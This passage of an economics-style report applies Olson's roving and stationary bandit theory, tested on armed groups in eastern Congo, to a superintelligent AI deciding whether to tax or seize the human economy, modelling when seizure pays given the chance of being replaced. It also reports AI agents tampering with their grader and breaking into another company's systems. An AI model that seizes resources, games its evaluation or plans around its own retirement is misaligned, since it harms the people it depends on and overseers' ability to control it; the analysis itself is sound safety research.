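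The replacement hazard may not affect this choice much. If a shutdown would take away both the AI's own factories and its hold on the human economy, the risk reduces the value of both, and the AI still prefers whichever grows faster. The hazard favors seizure when the AI could keep what it had taken despite a shutdown, or would already have used it for its goal.

Computing capacity for AI is growing much faster than 30% a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If this growth were used as the rate of return in Clark's formula, the rate would be 150% a year, and almost any human economy would count as slow-growing, as whale populations do.

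But growth in chip sales isn't a rate of return. A whale population grows by reproducing, while chip sales grow partly because buyers spend money from elsewhere. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed five large technology companies on course to spend more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

The return on a chip depends on how long it lasts and what it earns after electricity and other running costs. Suppose a chip costs 100 and is worthless after four years. If it earns 40 a year after running costs, the return is about 22% a year. If it earns 30, the return is about 8%, and if it earns 25, the buyer only gets the money back. Sales could grow 2.5-fold a year in any of these cases, at least until buyers ran out of money or lost patience.

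An AI might value computing for its own sake, not money. The number to compare with g would then be the rate at which its chips, power plants and factories could produce more of themselves from their own output. Chip sales don't measure that rate either, because human workers still build and supply the factories.

This dependence is also the main difference between the AI and the whaler, whose bank could pay interest without any whales. A dependent AI's data centers need people, so if it took the steel and electricity that its suppliers needed, its own 30% growth would fall too. It could still strip the parts of the economy that contributed little to its supplies, but those might be hard to identify because the people who make chips also need food, housing and hospitals.

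## 2000 to 2024: Armed groups in eastern Congo that taxed and then plundered

It is hard to tell from comparisons between countries whether rulers protect property because they expect to stay, or stay because they protect it. Economists had a better chance of finding out in eastern Congo, where the government lost control of much of the region in 1998 and armed groups took over. Some groups robbed villages and moved on, while others settled, kept rivals out and collected taxes. In 2000, a new games console changed how much the groups could earn by settling. In 2009, a deal between two presidents sent an army to drive one of the groups out of villages it had taxed for years.

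### A mineral too bulky to hide

Sony's PlayStation 2 needed coltan, an ore that people in eastern Congo dig by hand. When Sony announced a Christmas release, processing firms rushed to buy, and the daily price rose from $90 a kilogram to $590 before collapsing at the end of the year. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) used this price shock in *On the Origins of the State* to study when armed groups settle. Nobody had kept systematic records of what the groups did, so a team of ten surveyors spent about a week in each of 239 villages. They used people's memories to reconstruct a yearly history of each village and its mines (411 mines in total), going back to 1995.

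The coltan boom first brought fighting. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Armed groups then settled at the coltan mines, where they put up roadblocks, inspected porters' loads, charged a tax in proportion to each load, and guarded the miners. On the study's estimates, each doubling of the US coltan price raised the chance that an armed group controlled a coltan mine by about 5 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect came from mines close to an airstrip. Coltan left the region by plane, so armed groups gained little from a high world price at mines that planes couldn't serve.

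Gold was easier to hide from the armed groups than coltan. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, but a gold miner finds at most about 10 grams, which he can hide or even swallow, so a roadblock at a gold mine collects very little. The armed groups instead charged gold miners for permission to work. They also settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money, on average ten hours' walk from the mine. There they set up tax offices and taxed market sales. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006, as investors looked for safe assets, and each doubling made an armed group about 8 percentage points more likely to control such a village.

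The coltan boom had the opposite effect on village government. Groups that could tax ore at a roadblock had less use for tax offices and courts in the villages, and tended to close them. A stationary bandit therefore looks after the parts of the economic base he can tax, rather than all of it equally.

### When a promise to tax is believable

The armed group decides how much to take after the miners have dug, so it can promise to take 30% and then take everything. Sánchez de la Sierra worked out when the group will keep its promise, using a model that formalizes Olson's argument about time horizons.

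Let y be the value of what the miners produce in each period, v what the group could get per period as a roving bandit, m what the miners could earn elsewhere, and d the group's discount factor. If the group keeps its promise, it collects the tax every period. If it seizes everything, it gets y once, the miners leave, and it lives on v from then on. Keeping the promise pays only if the tax rate is above

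1 − d + d · v/y

The miners stay only if the tax rate is below

1 − m/y

Suppose y is 100, v is 20 and m is 30.

| Discount factor | Lowest tax the group will honor | Highest tax the miners will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 70% |

In the last row no tax rate suits both sides, so the miners leave, as they do whenever the discount factor is below 0.375. A group with a shorter horizon has to charge more for its promise to be believable, because a low tax isn't worth protecting if the group may soon lose it. In the version of McGuire and Olson's model with a one-year delay, an insecure ruler taxed at the same rate as a secure one. An insecure ruler can't do that here, because he could also seize the whole output.

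One armed man told the researchers that when his group knows it will leave a mine, "we try to steal as much as possible".

The price shocks don't test this part of the model, because a higher price makes a mine more valuable to hold but also attracts rivals who may take it, so an armed group's expected tenure may fall.

### Whether the villagers gained

Sánchez de la Sierra also asked whether people were better off under a stationary bandit. Income records didn't exist, so he used things people remember well: when they acquired cattle, how many weddings the village held (a wedding requires a high bride price), and how many people moved in. On an index of all three, villages under a militia scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the same villages with no stationary bandit, and villages under units of the Congolese army scored 0.32 higher. Villages under outside groups, most of which had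 ties to Rwanda, scored no higher than they did with no stationary bandit.

Armed groups may pick villages that are already getting richer. To account for this, he used a peace agreement that made many groups leave villages they had held in 2002. With this method, he estimated the gain from having a militia at 0.71 standard deviations and again found no clear gain from outside groups. The method assumes that the agreement affected these villages differently from others only by removing the groups, which is a strong assumption because the agreement also ended a war.

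His explanation is that militias and army units cared more about the population, but the details don't fit this very well. Regional militias account for most of the militias' effect, and households considered them legitimate in only 20% of cases, about the same as the outside groups. Villagers thought much better of their own village militias, but those produced no measurable gain, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. All of these groups had settled, but only some left people better off, which supports Skaperdas's doubt that settling is enough.

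### The FDLR in Basile

One of the outside groups was the FDLR, a rebel force formed by Rwandan ex-soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the 1994 genocide. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes it as one of the most brutal of more than a hundred armed groups in the region. From 2005, it controlled most of Basile, a forested district of about 3,100 square kilometers in the province of South Kivu.

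The FDLR governed Basile rather carefully. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) found that it collected a tax per head in 94% of its villages and road tolls in 83%. The average household paid about $65 a year, probably between 7% and 11% of its income. The rebels also ran courts. In 2007 and 2008, armed groups of any kind attacked about 6% of these villages a year, roughly half the rate elsewhere. The chiefs of several villages had asked the FDLR for protection, and it sent each village five or six fighters, rotated weekly.

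The same rebels raided villages they did not control and brought the stolen cows, goats and clothes back to villages they controlled. So their restraint in Basile can't have come from a dislike of robbery.

In March 2009, about 30,000 Congolese army and United Nations soldiers began an operation called Kimia II against at most 4,000 FDLR rebels. Congo's president had agreed to fight the FDLR as part of a deal with Rwanda over a rebellion in a different province, so the timing was probably unrelated to events in Basile. By December, the rebels had left the targeted villages without a fight, and by 2011 they had lost 90% of the villages they once held there.

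The FDLR fighters went only as far as the hilly forest of Itombwe, which borders Basile, and set up camps there. The army was spread too thinly to keep them in the forest. It never occupied about a fifth of the villages, and its soldiers often lived in barracks some distance from the other villages. The FDLR could no longer collect a tax every week, but it could still raid villages at night.

### Raids on the villages they had protected

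Henn and colleagues used the same kind of village histories to compare 18 villages that the FDLR had controlled in 2008 with 175 other villages in the provinces of North and South Kivu. They measured how much the yearly chance of an FDLR attack changed in Basile after 2009 and subtracted the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of anything that made the whole region more dangerous. They left out another 46 villages in Shabunda district because the army had withdrawn from there in 2011 and other FDLR units had moved in.

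The operation raised the yearly chance of an FDLR attack by 24 percentage points, from a base of 7%. (The paper's text describes a rise from 7% to 24%, but its tables give 24 points as the increase.) Before 2009, the two sets of villages had shown no sign of diverging. Including the Shabunda villages lowers the estimate to 18 points. When the researchers randomly labeled villages as former FDLR villages 10,000 times, the estimated effect was almost never as large as the actual one.

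The researchers went back in 2022 to find out how long the raids had lasted. In Basile and a neighboring district, attacks stayed above the comparison level for four to five years, although the estimates for single years are imprecise because there are so few villages. Former rebels said that by 2015 the army controlled the area well enough to keep them out, so they left for other provinces.

### Theft, revenge or reconquest

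Villagers may have reported more attacks because it was safer to talk once the rebels had gone. But that would explain the whole result only if about a quarter of the former FDLR villages had invented an attack each year. A public database of conflict events also shows a rise, though less precisely. The most convincing check came from 22 former FDLR members, who described 51 attacks and said that 42 were for pillage. Sixteen of those 42 were on villages in the study, and 12 of the 16 matched an attack that villagers reported, with dates no more than two years apart.

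Other armed groups did not attack the Basile villages more than before, and they did not become more violent in the villages they controlled. This suggests that the operation did not increase violence in general.

Revenge is a more serious possibility, because the FDLR's leaders did order it. Henn and colleagues recount in an earlier draft that the leadership told its units across the country to attack civilians to pressure the government, and UN experts recorded 1,199 human rights violations by the group between February and October 2009. Most of that violence took place well north of Basile, and it ended quickly.

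In Basile, the researchers asked villagers what the attackers had seemed to want. Attacks to steal rose by 22 percentage points and attacks to punish by 4, while attempts to retake a village did not rise. Villagers could have misread the attackers' motives, so the researchers also looked at where the rebels struck and whom they robbed. About two thirds of the raids were on villages that the army didn't control or had left unguarded, which makes little sense as a way to win back territory.

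The operation added about 4 percentage points to the yearly risk that the FDLR would attack the households of people from rich families, compared with less than half a point for most people. Rebels who wanted revenge would have gone after officials, members of rival militias and relatives of the chief, but these households faced little or no extra risk. The rebels knew whom to rob because they had informants in the villages, some of them relatives of local women whom the fighters had married.

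### Less than four months of taxes

While the FDLR held Basile, it could have robbed these villages at any time. Henn and colleagues estimated that pillaging a village brought in goods worth $5,465 on average, while taxing one brought in $17,902 a year, or about $1,490 a month. A group that gave up its taxes for one raid would be worse off after 3.7 months.

In the example of taking 20 a year or 100 at once, seizing was better for any ruler with an average remaining tenure under seven years. The FDLR's threshold was so much lower because raiders on foot can't carry much. The less of its base a plunderer can carry off, the shorter the time horizon it needs to be better off holding back. Villagers said that an FDLR raid lasted about half an hour and that the rebels left behind whatever was too heavy, such as cows, beans and some minerals. The average pillage took about $20 per household, less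 than a third of a year's tax.

The 3.7-month figure is rough. A few very large raids pull up the average value of a pillage, and villagers might have kept paying some tax after being robbed. More importantly, a group that still occupied a village had time to empty it and could have taken far more than in a night raid. The real threshold before 2009 was probably longer than four months, though still much shorter than the four years the FDLR had already spent there.

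The paper's appendix models the same choice. Each period, the bandit takes a share of a village's wealth, and the rest grows by a fixed factor. If he values income by its logarithm and spends nothing on protection, his optimal share is 1 minus his discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.98 he takes 2%, with 0.5 he takes half, and if he has no chance of coming back he takes everything.

### What the change cost the villagers

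| What the village suffered in a year | Share of villages before 2009 | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | 6% | 23 points |
| Plunder | 7% | 20 points |
| Rape | 4% | 12 points |
| Killing | 6% | 3 points, not significant |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different increases of 24, 18 and 10 points for the first three. Kidnapping rose the most because the rebels, who had no vehicles, forced villagers to carry the stolen goods into the forest.

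The average household lost about $24 a year less to taxes and theft combined than before. Taxes fell from $17,902 to $10,620 per village, or from about $67 to $40 per household, while theft rose by only about $3.50 a year per household. Taxes stayed lower after the raids had ended. Henn and colleagues describe the remaining tax as informal payments to state officers, although they also estimate that non-state armed groups still collected about $17 per household.

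The FDLR had charged a high price for protection, as Olson expected of a ruler with a monopoly. The Congolese army charged less but protected people badly. Whether the villagers were better off depends on whether $24 a year could make up for about five years of much more frequent rape and kidnapping, and the researchers do not make that judgment.

### Rebels who received posts in the army

Congo's government had dealt differently with other rebels, taking them into the national army under the Sun City agreement of 2004. The main groups were the RCD, which Rwanda backed, and local militias known as Mai-Mai. Within three years, the state controlled 40% of the villages that these groups had held, up from under 10%. Yet the groups attacked those villages less than before. The yearly chance of an attack fell by 7 percentage points relative to other villages, from a base of 19%, and kidnapping,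 looting and rape did not increase.

These rebels received positions in the army in exchange for their villages, whereas the FDLR in the forest received nothing. According to Sánchez de la Sierra, former members of armed groups preserved their chains of command inside the army and used their new positions to control illegal trade and collect illegal taxes.

People also learned from the agreement that they could gain by rebelling. Eastern Congo had few armed groups before it and many more in the years after, and several of the new ones demanded government jobs or senior army posts. Mutinies also became common. Laurent Nkunda, a former RCD commander, built a parallel force of about 10,000 troops. The incentive to rebel is easy to see, but the evidence that the agreement caused these changes is mostly their timing, backed by the judgment of researchers who know the region.

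Rwanda and many Congolese would not have accepted the same offer to the FDLR, so this contrast does not show that the government should have made one. The two cases also involve different groups in different years, and Sun City was part of the end of a national war. Henn and colleagues found a similar contrast across Africa, where rebel violence against civilians rose moderately after governments retook territory by force but not after peace agreements. But these are correlations, and governments may negotiate mainly where rebels are ready to stop fighting.

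### How close this comes to a test of the horizon

Kimia II is still the closest thing to an experiment on Olson's claim. In Basile, political decisions made by others ended one armed group's control of a known set of villages within a year. The rebels stayed nearby, with the same weapons, informants and dispositions as before. They began robbing the villages, which they had previously spared, once they could no longer expect to tax them.

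The main difficulty is that the rebels lost their income and their long time horizon together, and poverty may lead armed men to steal regardless of how far ahead they look. The researchers reasoned that poverty would have driven the FDLR to rob every village within reach. Instead, attacks rose only in villages where it now collected taxes rarely, not where it still collected them often. This supports the time-horizon explanation, but the FDLR had lost nearly all of its Basile villages at once, so few were left to compare. The earlier draft called the evidence on this point "only suggestive". The former fighters' accounts fit both explanations, including one man's statement that pillage was "the only mode of survival we had left".

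That remark also shows how the case differs from Olson's theory. Olson's insecure ruler still holds power and can choose between taxing and seizing, a choice the FDLR no longer had after 2009. A more direct test would look at the last months before the FDLR left, when it still held the villages and may have known that it was about to lose them. An AI that expects its developers to replace it is in the same position. One fighter recalled that the rebels had heard about the operation before the soldiers arrived. If they stripped the villages before leaving, that would be strong evidence for the theory, but the data are yearly and can't separate those months from the rest of 2009.

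The results also depend on 18 villages in one district, Basile, so anything else that happened there around 2010 could have produced the same pattern. The most obvious candidate is a 2010 American law that discouraged manufacturers from buying certain minerals from eastern Congo, including the tantalum in coltan. Half of the FDLR's villages had coltan, compared with 6% of the comparison villages. When Henn and colleagues let coltan villages follow their own path from year to year, the estimated rise in attacks was 26 points, slightly higher than before.

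Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that looting of civilians increased after the law reduced what armed groups could earn from minerals. They too explained this with Olson's stationary bandit. This second case is useful because it shows the same result from a different cause, but the groups again lost income and a reason for restraint at the same time.

Kimia II also took the FDLR from years of expected taxes to almost none in a single step, so it can't show how high the risk of removal has to be before a group starts to plunder, or whether a group that merely felt less safe would have taken a little more. And the raids depended on the army being strong enough to push the rebels out of the villages but too weak to keep them out. By 2015 the army could keep them out, and the raids stopped, even though the FDLR had no more of a future in those villages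 than in 2010.

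## 2025 to 2026: Olson's theory applied to a superintelligence

Thompson considers a ruler that no army could drive out, unlike the FDLR, which lost its villages to a stronger army. His paper, which he first posted in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, is about a superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The AI in his example wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson argues that it may hold back out of self-interest, whereas many writers on AI safety expect such an AI to take everything. He works through four cases, and people have less power over the AI in each case than in the one before.

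Joshua Gans had already given a different reason to expect restraint from an AI in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The paper starts from a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI begins with no power and can gain it only by switching on a second AI that specializes in gaining power. But the specialist would have its own aims and would soon be stronger, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem as the humans who built it. Because it foresees this, it leaves the specialist switched off and gets its materials by trade.

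This argument assumes that an AI can't become more powerful without handing that job to an AI with different goals. Time horizons play no part in it. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goal. An AI might also avoid the problem by copying itself, since an exact copy would presumably have the same goals. Thompson considers the harder case, in which the AI can control any helpers it creates.

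### While people can still punish it

In Thompson's first case, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can let the theft go, or they can use resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI by fining it, capping its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it prefers buying to being punished, so it buys whenever it expects people to punish theft. People will punish theft only if they lose less by doing so than by letting it go.

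Suppose punishing the AI costs people 10. They will punish a theft that costs them 50 but not one that costs them 5, so the AI can steal small amounts without being punished. Thompson accepts this and compares it to the crime every society tolerates because stopping all of it would cost too much. But his model contains only one theft, and an AI could commit many small ones.

The model also assumes that people notice the theft. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies what happens when people judge AI systems imperfectly and restrict the ones that seem to misbehave. Honest compliance does best only when penalties are moderate, because misbehavior is still worthwhile under weak penalties and very strong ones increase the incentive to fake good behavior or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI test in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their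 effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Moving to a rival

Thompson next supposes that nobody can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs rule the neighboring territories. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival. If the local AI ever takes everything, they leave for good. A patient AI therefore "skims", taking little enough that people stay.

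Competition helps people here because each AI is the only thief in its own territory, so the AIs compete to attract people. In the valley, ten thieves competed to rob the same people and nearly ruined it. If the AIs could reach into each other's territory, which seems likely for software on a shared network, their competition would become ruinous too.

People also have to be able to leave. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, pointed out that the weak can protect themselves with a boycott if they are mobile and the strong are not. A boycott fails in the reverse case, and an AI could probably copy itself to another continent much faster than people could move a zinc mine there.

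### Tax or seize everything

If the AIs collude, or one of them defeats the rest, people have nowhere else to go. In that case Thompson relies on Olson's concept of encompassing interest. McGuire and Olson's ruler chooses a tax rate in a model without time. Thompson adds time to the model and takes the size of the tax as given.

Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything once, T the tax it could collect every year instead, s what it can still take each year after a seizure, and d its discount factor. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and that T is larger than s. Taxing forever is worth

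T / (1 − d)

and seizing everything now is worth

S + d · s / (1 − d)

Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing when

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing the base instead of seizing it. The left side is what it gains next year by having waited, since seizing an intact base would then yield S and a stripped one only s.

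In the opening example, S is 100, T is 20 and s is 2, so d must be at least 80/98, or about 0.816. At a 5% rate of time preference, that threshold corresponds to a replacement hazard of about 14% a year, the same switching point found in the example. Other numbers give very different answers.

| Change to the example | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes | Highest replacement hazard | Average remaining tenure at that hazard |
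|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.816 | 14.3% | 7 years |
| The stripped base yields nothing | 0.80 | 16% | 6 years |
| The stripped base yields 10 a year | 0.889 | 6.7% | 15 years |
| Seizure brings in 200 | 0.909 | 4.5% | 22 years |
| The tax brings in only 10 a year | 0.918 | 3.6% | 28 years |
| Seizure brings in 500 | 0.964 | none | none |

In the last row, even an AI that nobody could ever replace would seize everything if it had a 5% rate of time preference.

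Thompson writes that the AI holds back under "surprisingly weak conditions", but he doesn't estimate any of these quantities.

S is the most worrying of them because a stronger agent can carry off more. FDLR raiders on foot had to leave most things behind, but a superintelligence with trucks, ships and robots could strip a city. It might also collect more tax, but people can pay tax only out of what they produce in a year, while it can seize what they have built up over decades.

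The same inequality applies when people can move to a rival, except that the AI skims instead of taxing. An impatient AI takes everything before anyone can leave, so the chance to leave protects people only from an AI that is already fairly patient. Competition can also make restraint harder to sustain. If a rival forces the AI to cut its take from 20 a year to 10, the AI needs an expected tenure of 28 years instead of seven before it prefers skimming to seizing. By Thompson's own inequality, then, exit is not a separate safeguard, although he concludes that the worst outcome requires sanctions, exit and patience all to fail together.

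Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep taxing indefinitely. It gives the AI a reason to wait a year, after which the AI faces the choice again and will stop taxing if it no longer passes.

### Life under a rational autocrat

Thompson doesn't claim that people would be free, but he writes that an AI that enslaved them would be a "rational slave-owner" and would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raised output enough. He also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more. But as with Olson's kings, nobody could hold the AI to such a promise.

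A larger stake in the economy doesn't always lead an AI to do less damage. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modeled AI agents that divert some of their firms' computing capacity to an unauthorized task, which raises the risk of a loss across the whole economy. An AI that controls many firms gives more weight to that risk, as Olson would expect. But it also takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay by reducing the demand for labor. Putting more firms under one AI can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

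Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns, based on the monopolist case, that this could backfire, since a powerful AI with a short horizon has the incentives of a roving bandit. Both sides may be right. A short horizon makes an AI less likely to seek control of an economy, but more likely to plunder one that it already controls. Which effect matters more depends on how likely people are to give such an AI control anyway.

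### Paying before the ivory arrives

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from humans, so it has no future taxes to protect. Thompson's answer comes from Leeson's study of trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, traveled inland from the Angolan coast to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns, and most of the villages they visited had no defenses. A stock of tusks made a village a target for raids. The village could stay safe by producing only enough to live on, but then it had nothing to sell.

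Credit solved this problem. The caravan paid first, often in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, and the villagers collected the ivory or rubber afterward. There was little to steal when the caravan arrived, and the villagers soon used up the payment, so the caravan couldn't easily take it back. Credit also gave the caravan a reason to keep its debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

The caravan still had to be willing to wait. Suppose the trade is worth 50 to it when the ivory arrives a year later, and staying at home is worth 40. It will pay in advance only if its discount factor is above 40/50, or 0.8. Some villages held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they couldn't leave in the forest until a buyer had paid. If raiding such a village is worth 45, the caravan needs a discount factor above 0.9, and if a raid is worth more than 50, no caravan is patient enough.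 Leeson argues that these villages demanded tribute from trading caravans, partly to make up for their losses to raids.

The evidence comes from about 20 European travelers. They rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century but often do in the second, after Portugal had banned the slave trade in Angola and caravans wanted more ivory, rubber and wax. The timing fits Leeson's explanation. But collecting ivory took months, and hunters may have wanted payment in advance whether or not they feared a raid.

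In Thompson's version, people produce only enough zinc to live on. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore them and get zinc elsewhere, or pay now for zinc they will produce later. The AI will pay if its discount factor is at least the value of ignoring them divided by the value of the trade. So this AI also needs some patience to trade, and one whose goal ends this afternoon would not pay for zinc that arrives next month.

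Leeson's exception for livestock is a bigger problem for Thompson. People can delay making next year's chips or repairing a power line until the AI pays them, but they can't hide the power stations, mines and data centers that already exist. A modern economy is more like the village with the cattle than the village with the uncut rubber, and an AI with one chance to take from it could take a great deal. The AI might also force people to work instead of paying them, as the caravans did with slaves.

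Thompson says that people are worse off here than under a patient monopolist, but the payoffs in his model imply the opposite. People who sell on credit get their best possible result, while the monopolist's subjects pay tax and get nothing in return. The payoffs differ because Thompson lets only the sellers withhold output. If the monopolist's subjects could also withhold it, they could bargain over the tax.

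### A backup is not secure tenure

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient. He argues that humans die but an AI "can be backed up", so most of its existence lies in the future and it will give the future more weight.

A backup preserves the AI's software, but the inequality depends on how long the AI controls the economy. A retired model stored on a disk collects nothing, just as a deposed king collects no taxes while he is still alive. Suppose an AI faces a 2% chance each year that a hardware failure destroys it and a 20% chance that its developers replace it. Backups remove the 2% risk, but the remaining 20% risk, combined with a 5% rate of time preference, gives a discount factor of 0.76, which is still below the 0.816 required in the example.

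A long life does not make an agent patient either, since an AI that could run for a thousand years might still care only about its current task.

Thompson's best defense is that he assumes an AI too strong for humans to remove. Its developers can't replace it, so its risk of losing power comes only from rival AIs and from changes to its own goals. But an AI that strong is also the most likely to be able to build its own robots and power plants. Thompson's argument holds only if the AI is secure and still depends on people, and both may not be true for long.

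### Are people worth the resources they use?

Thompson's paper has received little published criticism, and no point-by-point reply seems to have appeared. Tyler Cowen recommended it on Marginal Revolution as a contribution to a literature he thought had too few formal models, and added that no single paper should be the final word. Writers had already been arguing for years about one of its assumptions, that the AI gains more from people's work than it would from the land, energy and materials those people use.

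Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at everything, including making zinc, it gains by leaving the zinc to them. Its computing power is limited, so time spent on zinc is time it can't spend designing nanomachines, while people have less valuable things to do with their time.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the principle of comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. One country is faster at making both, but trade still helps each of them. It cuts the labor needed to get what they want from 26 hours to 25 for the faster country and from 50 to 45 for the slower one. But Yudkowsky points out that this calculation assumes both countries go on existing, and leaves out whether the faster one would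 gain more by taking the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the AI trades two hamburgers for one video, because the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20 and the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one. But if the AI takes the 10,000 joules the person would have used, it can make 500 videos.

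In Thompson's model, this objection concerns s, the yearly take after a seizure. He assumes that s is smaller than T because a robbed population produces less. If the AI can use the seized land and energy better than people did, s may be larger than T. In that case, no discount factor below 1 satisfies the inequality, so making the AI more patient would not help people.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people who ask why an AI would trade when it could steal are picturing a swap of existing objects. Trade also creates new value, which an AI couldn't get by stealing what already exists. This is a good argument about skilled work that people do willingly, but it is weaker for work that an AI could force them to do, an exception that *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) emphasizes.

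Another reply is that computing power will stay scarce, so an AI will always have more valuable things to do than ordinary work. The economics writer Noah Smith made a well-known case for this in 2024. In a later repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stressed that he had called well-paid human work possible, not certain. Scarcity can also work against people, because an AI that is short of computing power has a reason to take the electricity and land it needs to build more. A comment on *AI alignment through comparative advantage* compares this to two castaways on an island with just enough food for both. They do best by cooperating, unless one can use the other's food to make a copy of itself.

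Even when trade continues, it may not pay enough. Charles Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that the principle of comparative advantage shows who should do which task to produce the most, but doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on.

The critics are right that comparative advantage alone can't protect people from an AI that can replace them, but their argument is much weaker for an AI that depends on people. Sunlight and copper are of little use to an AI that needs human workers to turn them into chips, so it gains less by plundering the economy than by taxing it.

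### When the AI no longer needs people

That could change gradually as robots take over more of the work. Suppose the AI has a replacement hazard of 5% and the usual 5% rate of time preference, and that S and T stay at 100 and 20. At first, a stripped base would yield only 2 a year, so the AI would tax. It would switch to seizing once its robots could get about 12 a year from the stripped base, which is still less than the 20 it collects in tax. An AI with no risk of being replaced would wait until they could get 16. So people could lose their protection while they were still more productive than the robots that would replace them.

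Lo and Zhao reach a related result without assuming that AI systems plan ahead. In their model, some AIs spend resources on helping humans, while competing AIs spend everything on copying themselves. Helping people in general gives an AI no advantage, because its rivals also benefit from a thriving human population, which is Olson's problem of the small stake. Helping is an advantage only because many copies of an AI can fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the AIs that helped them.

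That advantage disappears if AIs become good enough at restoring themselves. It can also disappear without new technology, because a growing number of AIs has to share limited human help. People may also stop rewarding helpful AIs, since checking how an AI behaves takes effort and everyone else shares the benefit. But as long as AIs can't recover from failures alone, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions even AIs that harm people can't drive that population to zero.

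Thompson concedes that his main argument doesn't cover a self-sufficient AI. He expects such an AI to have little reason to steal, because it doesn't need what people make, but he accepts that it could greatly harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, if both sides could agree on terms and enforce them cheaply.

Yet an AI that doesn't need human labor may still want the land and energy that people live on. It can then take them, along with almost anything people might offer instead. People also can't bribe an AI that wants nothing they have. The bribe works only if they have something that the AI values and can't seize, which is the same condition that made credit work in the African villages.

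In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that people should give AIs property rights. He expects that AIs that had come to rely on the property system would not want to undermine it by robbing humans, partly because each might fear being the next victim. This restraint might outlast the need for human labor, because the AIs' stake would be in the system of rules instead of in human output. However, AIs might be able to respect each other's property while taking that of humans. The European settlers in America, an example Yudkowsky uses, had property law of their own and still took the land.

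## How long an AI would hold its base, and how long it would need it

Applying Thompson's inequality to a real AI requires knowing how long the AI could expect to hold its economic base and how long it would depend on people. AI companies publish retirement dates for their models, which roughly indicate how long an AI could hold its base. Two well-informed forecasters differ by about forty years on how long it would depend on people.

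### How long models stay in service

No AI has ruled an economy, so the closest thing to a record of tenure is how long a company keeps a model running before retiring it, usually to free computing capacity for newer models. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a similar list from Google. Anthropic and OpenAI put a date in the names of most Claude and GPT versions, usually close to the release date. Google lists the release date itself.

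| Model | Version or release date | Retirement date | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
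| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | February 2024 | April 2025 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |

The average tenure is about 19 months and the median is 16. If the risk of retirement were constant, a model with an average tenure of 19 months would have about a 47% chance of being retired within a year. The table leaves out models that are still in service, so it makes tenures look somewhat shorter than they are. The bias is probably small for Anthropic, which had set a retirement date for every model dated before October 2025.

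But a constant hazard doesn't describe retirement very well, because companies announce it in advance. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. A model that can search the web could look up its own retirement date, so its position is closer to that of the agent with a known end date described earlier.

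OpenAI also reserves the right to shorten the notice when it has safety concerns. A misaligned AI would have to expect that exception to apply to it, so its risk of losing its base would depend on whether anyone had detected the misalignment.

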